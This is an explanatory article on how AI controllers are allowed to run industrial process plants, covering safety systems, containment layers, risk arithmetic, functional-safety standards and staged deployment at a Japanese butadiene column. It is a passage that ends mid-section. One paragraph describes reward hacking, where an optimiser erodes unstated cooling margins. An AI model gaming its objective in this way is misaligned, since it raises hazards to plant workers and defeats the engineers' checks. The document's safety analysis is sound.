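# How regulators and plant organisations come to trust AI with industrial control, and how long it takes

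## What it means for AI to run a plant without human sign-off

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water treatment plants run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Computers compare the readings with target values and adjust valves and motors to correct any difference. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT). People in a control room monitor these systems, choose many of the targets and step in when something goes wrong.

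Some plant owners have handed part of that human work to artificial intelligence (AI). AI here means software that learned its behaviour from data or from practice in a simulator, unlike older control software, which follows rules an engineer wrote. In some of these plants, the AI changes temperatures and flows without human sign-off, meaning that no person approves an action before it takes effect. What managers and regulators ask for before they allow this depends on where the AI sits in the control system. A single distillation column shows the possible places.

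### One column, from sensor to valve

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a small chemical plant that includes a ten-tray column for separating acetone from isopropanol. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom. As the vapour rises through the trays, it becomes richer in acetone, which boils at a lower temperature. A condenser at the top uses cooling water to turn the vapour back into liquid. Pumps send part of this liquid out as product and return the rest to the column as reflux, which improves the separation. In steady operation, the simulated column stays at 1.0 bar and delivers 73.2 kilomoles an hour of product that is about 94% acetone.

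A sensor at the top of the column sends its pressure reading to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint, or target value. The usual kind of controller then adds a term proportional to the present error and a term that keeps growing for as long as the error lasts, so that even a small offset eventually disappears. If the pressure is too high, for example at 1.05 bar, the controller opens the cooling-water valve a little further, more vapour condenses and the pressure falls. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this chain of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security, and says that cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. The simulated plant has eight such loops.

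The loops run inside the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that carry out a plant's routine control and show operators its state. The loops also disturb one another. More steam drives more acetone out of the bottom product, but it also sends more vapour to the condenser, which raises the pressure. Advanced process control (APC) is software that coordinates many loops at once, usually with a fixed mathematical model of the process. Its most common form, model predictive control, calculates a series of future moves that would bring the column to its targets while keeping it within its limits. It carries out only the first move, then recalculates the series from fresh measurements. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) arranges these layers by speed, from the loops, which respond within seconds, to an economic optimiser at the top, which picks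 new production targets every few hours or days.

The operator can change a setpoint, switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly, start a standby pump or cut the feed. Much of the job is handling situations that the software's designers did not plan for. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that every automatic layer is designed for a process that stays within a set range. Outside that range, conventional automation can raise alarms or shut the plant down, but people have to find the cause and choose a remedy.

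An AI controller can work at any of these levels. It can replace a loop and drive the valve itself. It can replace the predictive controller or the economic optimiser and pass setpoints down to the DCS, while the ordinary pressure loop keeps running underneath. Or it can take over work from the operator. Vyas and Mercangöz tested this last arrangement by letting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, issue operator-level commands to a simulated plant. Alhazmi, who works at the Saudi chemicals company SABIC, did the same on a different simulated plant, with a model that could change setpoints within limits or start prepared procedures but had no command for moving a valve directly.

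Running a plant with AI and no human sign-off is well ahead of ordinary practice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, lists typical uses of AI at each level of a plant. Most involve detecting faults, predicting maintenance or making recommendations to operators, and the language models are mostly on the business network, away from the process.

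### The safety system stands apart

Suppose the column loses its cooling water. The pressure loop opens its valve fully, but the pressure keeps climbing. When it reaches a limit that engineers set in advance, a safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off the steam. The SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Each task of this kind is called a safety function. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) explains that engineers use a hazard analysis to work out how dependable each function has to be. They then give it a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how often it may fail dangerously.

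NIST describes the safety instrumented system (SIS) as often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a fault in the control system cannot disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. This separation also protects the plant if an AI makes a mistake. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the AI cannot bypass any of the 11 independent safety functions. Without any intervention, 18 of their 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models they tried, and a check on each proposed action before it took effect, the number fell to between five and eight. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, though, no single action they tested would have kept the plant running. The plant has to shut down in such cases, so the shutdown must work whatever the AI does.

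A shutdown interrupts production, and Alhazmi notes that process-safety incidents concentrate in the periods when a plant is stopping or starting up. Owners therefore want a smarter system that can act before a shutdown is needed.

### From advice to unattended operation

Suppose an AI controller calculates that the column could keep its product pure with 2% less steam. The mode determines what happens to that number.

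In advisory mode it appears on the operator's screen, and the operator enters it or ignores it. In shadow mode the AI goes on calculating from live data but nobody carries out its actions; engineers store them and compare them later with what the operators did. In closed loop the new setpoint goes straight to the DCS and the steam valve moves. (Control engineers also call the humble pressure loop "closed", because its output feeds back into its input. Applied to AI, the term means that no human sign-off stands between the calculation and the plant.)

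Closed-loop control takes two forms, supervised autonomy and unattended operation. Under supervised autonomy, an operator watches the column and can stop the AI, in which case conventional control takes over as the fallback. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy*, Sundeep Ravande, whose company sells AI software to plants, compares this to a self-driving car that still needs an attentive person in the driver's seat. In unattended operation, nobody is assigned to watch continuously. An alarm may still summon someone, but the column must run without human help until they arrive.

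Moving from advice to supervised autonomy is a big step because an operator who approves each move can prevent a bad one, whereas an operator who supervises can only correct it afterwards, once they notice it. CISA urges caution with AI that acts directly on the process because trouble can escalate before the operators know of it. A person who takes over from an AI also has to wait for the process to respond. *Shadow operator* (2023) shows this delay in a handover the other way, from a person to software. It describes a training system for air separation plants, built on model predictive control, with an adviser that suggests moves for the trainee to make and a supervisor that takes control when the trainee hands it over. In one recorded run, an analyser reading kept rising after the handover because the process responds slowly, before the supervisor brought the plant back to normal.

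### What is new about it

Plants have long let automatic systems act without human sign-off. Nobody approves each movement of the cooling-water valve, and nobody could keep up with them. Predictive controllers have long adjusted setpoints on their own, and a safety instrumented system would be useless if it had to wait for permission. The change is that learned controllers now make decisions that operators used to make. At an ENEOS Materials column in Japan, for example, operators set two valves by hand because the distributed control system and advanced process control could not handle them well, until an AI controller took over.

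Systems without AI can also do such work. Alhazmi ran 39 simulated episodes of upsets and changes in operating point. The plant tripped in 15 of them with the ordinary loops alone, and in none with the AI on top. An advanced controller that experts had designed for that plant also prevented every trip, and so did a scripted table of rules given the same information as the AI. The AI's advantage was that, with no training on the task, it named the correct cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in only 2.

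That generality appeals to plant owners but makes a safety review harder. An engineer can read a rule table line by line and ask what each rule would do if a sensor failed, but a trained model has no such list. Myklebust and colleagues point out that the specification enters only indirectly, through training data that may be incomplete, that the result is hard to explain, and that the same input may not always give the same output. The old argument for trusting automation, that competent people wrote down and checked its every response, therefore does not apply to a trained model.

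### The ARC scale and what a survey can show

Companies often describe their progress using a scale from ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm. The table shows what each level could look like on the column.

| Level | ARC's name | What it means | On the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | People make all decisions and perform all functions | Operators turn the valves by hand |
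| 1 | Operations assistance | Systems supply information, people run the plant | Screens show the pressure, operators move the valves |
| 2 | Regulatory automation | Control loops hold setpoints | The pressure loop moves the cooling-water valve |
| 3 | Advanced regulatory | Automation handles abnormal conditions that its designers foresaw | Programmed logic cuts the steam when the reflux vessel overfills |
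| 4 | Select autonomy | The system deals with certain situations itself and notifies people | A standby pump takes over from a failing one, and people make the repair |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The plant may need no human intervention | The column runs and recovers from faults with nobody present |

The scale measures how much a plant does by itself, whether or not it uses AI. Levels 2 and 3 already involve action without human sign-off, and conventional logic can switch pumps at level 4. Other firms number their levels differently. In ABB's *Autonomous systems*, the human role is at most passive from level 3 upwards, while ARC's level 3 still typically needs people on hand for the unexpected.

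The most prominent figures on the subject come from Schneider Electric's *Global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous operations* (2026), which surveyed 400 senior energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries. On average, they rated their organisations at 3.52 on the ARC scale and aim for 4.02 by 2030. Schneider presents these scores as "70% autonomy" today and 80% in 2030, and adds that close to a third of operations are already fully autonomous.

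The percentages match the average level divided by five. By that calculation, a level 2 plant, which has only ordinary control loops, would be 40% autonomous. But the levels are ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

The claim that a third of operations are fully autonomous is even less reliable. Schneider asked respondents to rate the "autonomous maturity within your organization", so the answers reflect how executives see their own companies. ARC Advisory Group expects different parts of one plant to be at different levels, and asks for a rating of each segment in its own questionnaire. National results vary widely. Pune Prahar's *India emerges as one of the most advanced markets for autonomous energy* (2026) reports that 48% of Indian organisations put themselves at full autonomy, against 31% worldwide, while Gear Technology India's *Manufacturing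 Automation* gives 8% for the United Kingdom. Some of that gap may be real, but some probably comes from people reading the question differently. If the 31% all chose level 5, everyone else averages about 2.9, which is far from a sector at "70% autonomy". ABB, which also sells control systems, still calls operation in all situations with nobody present "aspirational".

Schneider has an interest in the answer too, since it sells the systems that would take a customer from 3.52 to 4.02. The survey is still decent evidence of what executives want and how they like to describe their companies. Finding out how many plants run AI in closed loop would require counting the units where AI writes to the control system, and recording how many hours it does so and whether anybody is watching. The published results contain no such count. *Global Autonomous Adoption* (Soyka, 2026) reports that one of the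 projects Schneider holds up as an example was a seven-month proof of concept on a single unit at an Abu Dhabi refinery company.

### Two permissions, and who gives them

Permission for an AI to run a distillation column can mean two very different things. The AI may be allowed to optimise within limits, choosing the steam, reflux and pressure setpoints inside a range that engineers have fixed, while the safety instrumented system (SIS) remains unchanged as a backup. If it chooses badly, the product goes off specification or the plant trips, and the owner loses money. Alternatively, the AI may be allowed to perform a safety function, such as deciding whether to shut off the steam. A mistake there can leave a vessel above its pressure limit with nothing to stop it.

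Nearly all the practical interest is in optimisation. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used inside a safety function only in rare cases, and say that it would need extra steps, such as data preparation, training and monitoring for drift, that existing functional safety standards do not cover. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

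The optimiser and the safety instrumented system (SIS) are not perfectly separate, because the optimiser affects how often the SIS has to act. An optimiser that saves steam by running the column close to its pressure limit will use up margin that the SIS designers may have counted on. An optimiser can also leave more margin. In the 15 dangerous episodes of Alhazmi's simulation, the AI kept peak pressure slightly lower than the expert-designed controller did, but it ran one of the reactant feeds about 19% lower to do so. A reviewer who approves an optimiser therefore still has to ask how it affects the demands on the SIS.

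Plant management usually gives the permission to optimise through management of change, the formal review a plant carries out before altering equipment, software or procedures. Operators have no formal veto in most plants, but they can switch the AI off, and a controller they distrust will stay off. Regulators are involved where the law covers the plant or the product, and some use their own terms, such as the US nuclear regulator's autonomy levels. Government guidance can also be voluntary, as is CISA's recommendation to limit active AI control without a human in the loop.

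Certifiers matter much more for a safety function. They assess safety equipment against published standards, and Myklebust and colleagues expect them to ask for conformity with the newer technical reports and specifications on AI as well. Insurers can raise a premium or decline to cover a plant if they do not accept its safety case, though they do not approve setpoints. Insurers have reason to be careful because, as ABB concedes, the law has not fully settled who is liable when something goes wrong while an AI system is in control.

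## How the plant limits what the AI can do

Nobody can check a trained model by reading it line by line, but engineers can decide what it can control. Plants assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong and surround it with simpler equipment that people can check. Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) compares this layer to a "safety jacket" in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), and expects that in many cases it will have to consist of fixed rules.

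Suppose the AI on the distillation column sends a new steam setpoint to the distributed control system (DCS) every minute. A well-protected column has several measures to stop a bad setpoint from bursting a vessel, and each catches some failures and misses others. The limits and readings in the next few paragraphs are invented to show how the measures work.

### From the sensor to the shutdown

The first check is on the incoming data, before the AI calculates anything. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an input guard that tests the data's format, range and integrity. On the column, a guard like this would catch a broken temperature sensor that reads 900 degrees, or a signal that has frozen. It would miss a sensor whose reading has drifted from 78 degrees to 81, because both values are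 plausible.

It would also miss a set of readings that are each normal but never occurred together in the training data. The main international guidance on such problems is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety known as TR 5469. India's standards bureau adopted it word for word (BIS, 2024). The report warns that simple boundaries on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when a model has many inputs. Software that looks for unusual patterns can do better. But the AI's own confidence is not a reliable warning sign, because some models give wrong answers with high confidence.

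The next limit is a bound on each output. Engineers might let the AI move the steam between 90% and 110% of its normal flow, whatever it calculates. This stops gross errors, such as a software fault that would double the steam, but it doesn't stop bad combinations. Steam at 110% may be harmless when there is plenty of cooling water and dangerous when there is little. Narrower bounds would help, but BIS points out that an AI under very tight limits ends up behaving like the limiter, so the owner gains little by having the AI as well.

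A limit on the rate of change slows sudden moves. If the limit is half a percentage point a minute, even a wildly wrong command changes the steam gradually, and the operator has 20 minutes before it has moved by ten points. The limit does not stop an error that builds up slowly. It also slows the AI when a fast move would be right, for example when the column loses part of its cooling.

These checks don't help if the AI has stopped running and its last setpoint stays in place. A watchdog detects this using a timer that the AI must reset at regular intervals. If, say, three resets in a row fail to arrive, the DCS stops accepting the AI's setpoints. This catches a crashed program, a dead server or a cut cable, but not a program that runs normally and calculates nonsense, because that program keeps resetting the timer.

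When a check fails, a fallback takes over the column. This is usually the ordinary control loops, which hold the last good setpoints or move to safe ones that engineers chose beforehand. Google's cooling AI similarly hands control back to conventional automation. A fallback doesn't detect problems itself, and it takes over the column in whatever state the AI left it, so the switch has to happen while the column can still be brought to a safe state. On a slow process, that can mean switching well before anything looks wrong. Some plants may not have a good automatic fallback. At the ENEOS Materials column, conventional control never handled the two valves well, so the obvious fallback is an operator setting them by hand.

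The operator can switch the AI off when it fails in a way that no rule covers. This works only if the operator notices in time and judges the situation correctly. BIS gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too slow, unaware of black ice on the road. An operator could make the same mistake with an AI that has cut production for a good reason.

The last of these measures is a safety instrumented system (SIS) that the AI cannot write to. The AI should have no permission to change a trip limit, bypass a sensor or reset a shutdown, and preferably no network path to do so. The SIS then responds to a rise in pressure regardless of its cause, but it misses any hazard for which nobody installed a sensor or set a limit. It can also fail together with the AI if they share a sensor. If a shared pressure sensor read too low, the AI would add steam and the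 SIS would not detect the resulting rise in pressure.

### Staying inside every limit

An AI can stay within all of these limits and still drive the column towards a trip. Suppose a hot afternoon has made the cooling water warmer than usual. The AI raises the steam by half a percentage point every few minutes, because that keeps more acetone out of the bottom product. The pressure loop keeps the pressure at 1.0 bar by opening the cooling-water valve to 75%, then 85%, then 95%. Every reading is plausible, the steam is at 108%, no single step is large, and no alarm has sounded.

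Then a cooling-water pump slows down. The valve has only 5% of its travel left, so the loop can barely respond, and the pressure climbs until the SIS shuts off the steam. Switching to the fallback at that point would hardly help, since the fallback controls the pressure with the same valve.

What the column lacked was a limit on the state of the plant, as opposed to a limit on each command. An engineer who had foreseen this afternoon could have written a rule against adding steam once the cooling valve is more than 85% open. BIS describes a more general method, the control barrier function. In its simplest form, engineers define a margin *h* between the present state and a limit, and require that

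d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k h*

which means that the margin may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. Take a pressure limit of 1.2 bar and let *k* be 0.1 per minute. At 1.0 bar the margin is 0.2, so the pressure may rise by at most 0.02 bar a minute. At 1.15 bar the margin is 0.05 and the permitted rise is only 0.005 bar a minute. The permitted speed falls to zero as the margin does, so the pressure can approach the limit but cannot cross it. A filter between the AI and the plant predicts the effect of each proposed action and blocks any that would break the rule, or switches to conventional control.

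The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's prediction. On the hot afternoon, the filter's model would have to account for the cooling valve being almost fully open and for the chance that a pump might slow. If the model assumed that cooling would remain available, the filter would approve the extra steam, because the pressure was not rising. Engineers can allow for such disturbances by assuming the worst case, but this shrinks the operating envelope and reduces the savings.

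An optimiser is also more likely than chance to end up in a state like this. TR 5469 lists reward hacking as a concern, where a system trained to maximise a score finds a solution that scores well but breaks an unstated assumption. If the score counts product purity and steam but not spare cooling capacity, the AI isn't rewarded for keeping any. That can lead to more demands on the SIS, as the IET also warns.

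### Counting the layers

Process engineers quantify this with layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts an accident sequence and multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. The plant then compares the result with a target it set in advance. The example below uses round numbers that do not come from any plant.

| | Conventional controller | AI causes more faults | AI, and no operator response |
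|---|---|---|---|
| Control faults | 0.1 a year | 1 a year | 1 a year |
| Operator's alarm response fails | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10 | no credit |
| Resulting demands on the SIS | one in 100 years | one in 10 years | one a year |
| SIS fails | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Relief valve fails | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Accidents | one in 1,000,000 years | one in 100,000 years | one in 10,000 years |

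In the first column the multiplication is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one accident in a million years. An AI that causes ten times as many faults makes accidents ten times as frequent. If the owner then decides that nobody needs to watch the column, this removes one of the safeguards, the operator who responds to alarms. The risk goes up by another factor of ten, even though the AI, the SIS and the relief valve have not changed.

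Human sign-off lowers the figure in the first row by preventing some faults. The alarm response in the second row comes from whoever is watching the column, whether or not they approve the AI's moves. A plant that goes from advisory mode to supervised autonomy therefore risks more faults but can keep its credit for the alarm response, as long as the operator still knows the column well enough to act. Unattended operation puts that credit at risk too, because the plant keeps it only if someone called by the alarm can arrive before the pressure reaches the limit.

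The containment measures also mainly affect the first row. If bounds, rate limits and a good fallback stop nine out of ten of the AI's errors from becoming control faults, the plant is back to 0.1 faults a year. Without an operator, it would still need another tenfold reduction in risk, for example from an SIS function that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

### What IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim

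Engineers cannot choose these figures freely, because IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, limits the credit they can give an ordinary control system, meaning one that does not meet the requirements for safety equipment. The limits refer to the bands that define each safety integrity level (SIL). *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) gives one set of bands for functions that act on demand and another for those that work continuously.

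| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The example's 0.1 control faults a year is close to the lowest figure a plant may use. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), which belongs to Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the limit as 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. SIL 1 begins at the same point, and Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, explains that anyone who claims a lower rate has in effect declared the controller to be SIL 1 safety equipment. A vendor whose AI seems to fail once in a century therefore cannot simply enter 0.01 in the first row. An engineer can enter a figure higher than 0.1, and that may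 be the honest choice for a new AI with little operating history.

The plant also cannot claim more credit for the operator's alarm response. A plant that counts its control system as a safeguard may claim a risk reduction factor of ten at most, and the British definition that the laboratory uses treats operator actions as part of the control system. A second limit, which Kenexis calls crucial, allows only two control-system items per accident scenario. The example already has two, the control fault that starts the sequence and the alarm response, so the plant could not add credit for output bounds and a watchdog in the same DCS, however well they work. It could claim credit for one of these automatic measures instead of the operator's response, but only if the measure is independent of whatever failed.

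Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. According to Ed Marszal of Kenexis, a standby computer that takes over when the main one breaks down does not count as redundancy in this sense. The same reasoning applies to a second copy of an AI model, which will make the same mistakes as the first when given the same inputs. TR 5469 suggests varying the development team, training data, hardware and sensors to make shared errors less likely.

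The SIS and the relief valve in the example are within the rules, but the SIS in the third column is at the limit of this method. A failure rate of 1 in 100 is where SIL 2 begins. Without an operator, the SIS gets one demand a year, which is the most the on-demand scale covers. If the AI caused two faults a year, the engineers would have to redo the analysis on the continuous scale.

The relief valve matters most because it is mechanical and shares no software or sensors with the other protections. Without it, the third column of the table would show one accident in 100 years. Some hazards have no such mechanical protection. Kenexis describes reactors that depend entirely on the control system and the SIS, which together often have to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. The control system can be credited with a factor of ten at most, and sometimes with none, so the SIS must provide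 a factor of at least 1,000. For these reactors, Kenexis replaces simple multiplication with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how each component's failure could spread. An owner who wants to try closed-loop AI would do better to start with a column that has a relief valve.

### Why a trained model is hard to approve as a safety function

All of this concerns an AI outside the SIS. An AI inside it would itself decide when to shut off the steam, which raises a different problem. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that engineers can treat such a controller as a black box and set its SIL as they would for any other equipment, because the required level follows from the consequences of a failure. Only the rules for assessing whether the controller meets that level may have to change. The paper adds that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always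 override them, but this exemption would be hard to use in unattended operation.

Manufacturers can measure how often a valve or a circuit board fails at random as it ages. Software does not age, and it is difficult to assess because its failures are systematic, which ISO/IEC defines as having a certain cause that only a change to the design or to procedures can remove. Every copy has the same fault, which appears whenever its trigger conditions occur. Assessors therefore look at how engineers built the software, checking whether each requirement leads to a piece of code and each piece of code to a test.

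A conventional pressure trip is easy to assess. It must shut off the steam above a set pressure, which takes a few lines of logic, and a technician can raise the test pressure and watch the valve close. A trained model has no such written specification, only training data and a score, so an assessor cannot point to the part that deals with loss of cooling. If the developers add examples to improve its response to that hazard, they may worsen its response to another, so they cannot check each protection separately. Ordinary software tests also rely on the program having roughly the same structure as the problem, and a neural network usually does not have that structure.

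Plant data contain few examples of dangerous events, because such events are rare in a well-run plant and nobody will let an AI push a real column above its pressure limit to see what happens. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Developers therefore have to simulate these events and show that the simulator is realistic enough. TR 5469 suggests checking that the test data cover every hazard in the plant's hazard analysis, include reasonable variations of each, and are large and diverse enough, and that the results stay stable when the inputs change slightly. A model that passes these checks can still become outdated when someone replaces a sensor with a slightly different one.

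The finished model can in principle be tested as a black box, but supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands takes thousands of representative demands. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other sources, and the standards don't yet specify which.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies cases by what the AI does and by how well existing methods can deal with it. The first classification has six usage levels. The definitions below follow TR 5469, and the examples apply them to the column.

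| Usage level | Position of the AI | On the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | AI decides when to shut off the steam |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | AI checks the SIS pressure sensor for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically | AI helps to write the shutdown logic |
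| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function without automatic decisions | AI helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI changes the steam setpoint |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI shows a pressure forecast on a separate screen |

The second classification sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose values they set by hand. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but additional methods can meet the remaining safety requirements. For class III, no suitable methods are known. Deep neural networks will usually be in class II or III.

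At level D, the ordinary standards are enough for any class of AI, and the model may keep learning while it runs. At every other level, class II must meet extra requirements, class III has no accepted route, and learning must stop before the AI goes into service.

An optimiser can fall under level C even though it is outside the SIS. The report's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and an AI that sets the steam can easily do that. To place the optimiser at level D, the owner would have to show that it cannot affect the safety function at all, which is difficult if its benefit comes from running the plant closer to its limits. On this reading, most closed-loop controllers that use neural networks need more than the ordinary standards, even though they perform no safety function.

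In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of a German occupational safety institute criticised the scheme while the report was still a draft. They argued that the usage levels ignore the actual risk, so an AI on a small water heater could be at the same level as one on a chlorine reactor. They also found the technology classes close to circular, because the classes depend on compliance with standards that do not yet address AI, rather than on the technology's features. Both objections still apply to the published version. The scheme helps identify which questions to ask about an AI, but a plant still needs its own hazard analysis to know how much the answers matter.

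### Where the standards stand

TR 5469 has been available since January 2024, but as a technical report it contains only guidance, with no requirements that a certifier could check. Two other documents are meant to supply those requirements.

The third edition of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which IEC 61511 and other industry standards build, will replace the 2010 edition. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and the new edition is still in development. In the draft of Part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies by itself to class I software and together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The draft mentions class III software only in a note, which allows safety integrity levels (SILs)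 for the hardware that runs it.

By contrast, BSI describes the draft of Part 3, on software, as covering classes I, II and III, and mentions TS 22440 only as a source of further details. If the published text keeps this wording, developers of class III systems may read it as permission, although TR 5469 identifies no adequate method for such systems. Part 1 will do little to resolve this, since IEC describes the change on AI as a clarification of scope and refers readers to outside guidance.

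That makes TS 22440 the more important document for anyone who wants to certify a neural network. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of TS 22440 as a set of requirements for three cases: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI, and AI as a development tool. The second case is the relevant one for most plants. The IET reports that ISO and IEC approved the work in September 2023 and planned to publish in 2026. According to ISO/IEC's listing, the comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still referred to the specification as a committee draft.

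The general standard is close to publication, but the specification it relies on for class II was still a draft this autumn. A company that wants approval today for a neural network in a safety function has to build its own argument and persuade an assessor to accept it. In some industries it can't do even that, because certain standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions, as ISO/IEC notes.

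### Earlier warnings, and who acts on them

The best reason for wanting AI in a safety function is that it could respond earlier than a conventional trip, which waits until a reading crosses a limit, when the hazard is already present. Flehmig and colleagues studied ships refuelling with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns at concentrations of 4% and above, and the emergency shutdown acts only when the gas reaches that level. Their AI estimates the size of a leak from the first sensor readings, then forecasts how the gas will spread, with an uncertainty range for each forecast. This takes seconds, whereas a detailed physical simulation would take hours.

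In tests, the AI's average error in hydrogen concentration was 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. That is a good result, but the data came from releases in an open-ended rectangular channel, because there is no public dataset for the confined space on a ship where the tank connects. An AI that reliably gets the concentration right could close a valve before there is enough hydrogen to burn. The IET accepts that the benefit of using AI may well outweigh the occasional mistake where a wrong decision would do little harm, or where AI can detect serious threats that nothing else could. It is more doubtful about high-consequence plants, where engineers already know how to reach a tolerable risk with conventional equipment.

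Functional safety engineers reply that a plant can have the early warning without giving the AI the safety function. In the hydrogen study by Flehmig and colleagues, the AI advises the operators at usage level D, and an independent shutdown with conventional logic still acts at the 4% limit. The shutdown still works if the AI misses a leak or raises a false alarm, though a false alarm may lead the crew to interrupt the fuelling for nothing. Myklebust and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the hydrogen study, outline a similar precaution for the rare cases in which AI is part of a safety function. A monitor compares the AI's output with a safe range and can switch to a simple backup that brings the plant to a safe state.

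This is a strong reply wherever a conventional sensor can detect the hazard, even if late. It is weaker for hazards that only a camera or a complex pattern of signals can reveal, because there may be no conventional trip to fall back on. It also assumes someone is there to read the forecast. In unattended operation, an early warning is useful only if it can close a valve automatically. A plant could allow the AI to trigger a shutdown but never to prevent one. The conventional trip would keep its full credit, and the AI's mistakes would cause unnecessary shutdowns, with the risks of restarting. If the owner also wanted the AI's warning to replace the operator's alarm response in the calculation, the AI would count as a safeguard, and someone would have to show how often it fails.

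## The steps from simulation to direct control

Bounds, watchdogs and trips limit the harm an AI can do, but they don't show whether it can run a column well. Plant owners find that out gradually. They begin in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm, and give the AI more influence only after it has done well with less. A cautious project goes through seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What the team tests | Who decides | Reason to move on | Reason to go back |
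|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Operators' workload, past attempts at automation, hazard analysis | Whether the task has clear limits and is worth automating | Plant management and the production team | Clear target, useful data, workable fallback | Ordinary control would do, or nobody can define success |
| Simulator | Design information, plant records | Whether the simulator matches the plant and the AI can control it | Process and control engineers | Simulator reproduces past runs, AI copes with disturbances | Simulator and records disagree |
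| Engineering review | Trained model, past data that include upsets | Stability, reasons for each move, links to alarms and trips | Process and safety engineers | Engineers can explain the moves and see a benefit | Strange moves or no clear benefit |
| Shadow or advisory mode | Live data, operators' judgement | Whether the moves suit the real plant | Production team, with its operators | Operators accept the moves and quality holds | Swings, poor quality, frequent rejections |
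| Time-limited closed-loop test | Operating envelope, fallback, success criterion | Whether the AI can run the unit by itself | Plant management, through management of change | AI meets the criterion | Takeovers, bad product, extra trips |
| Routine supervised use | Maintenance plan, rules for new model versions | Seasons, feed changes, altered equipment | Plant management | Performance and savings last | Performance drifts, or the plant changes |
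| Wider use | A new task with its own hazard analysis | All of the above again | Company management and the new unit's team | New unit passes the earlier steps | The only evidence comes from the old unit |

Some companies add a step before moving to a production plant. Mitsui Chemicals tried its AI on a real plant that it keeps for training, according to *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回） 議事録* (2023), the minutes of a safety council at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In that trial, the AI's advice cut the time needed to change the production load by about 40% compared with the operators' usual moves. Mitsui started work on a version for a production plant only after this trial.

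The ENEOS Materials column at Yokkaichi is the best-documented case of AI control going from simulator to routine use. The plant belonged to the chemicals company JSR until April 2022, when the oil company ENEOS bought that part of the business. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, supplied the AI, and Japan's industry ministry, METI, subsidised the trial. Nearly all the published evidence comes from the companies themselves.

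### Choosing the column

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Waste heat from other processes supplies part of the heat, and steam supplies the rest. The amount of waste heat varies, and rain or snow can cool the column suddenly. Swings in the liquid level at the bottom reduce quality, while using extra steam as a precaution raises costs. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to maintain quality without wasting steam.

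Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, explained the choice at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, his team wanted to keep conventional control where it worked. They looked for a task that still needed frequent operator action and had a clear objective, useful data and a worthwhile benefit. The plant had already tried ordinary control loops and advanced process control (APC) on these valves, but neither could handle the disturbances.

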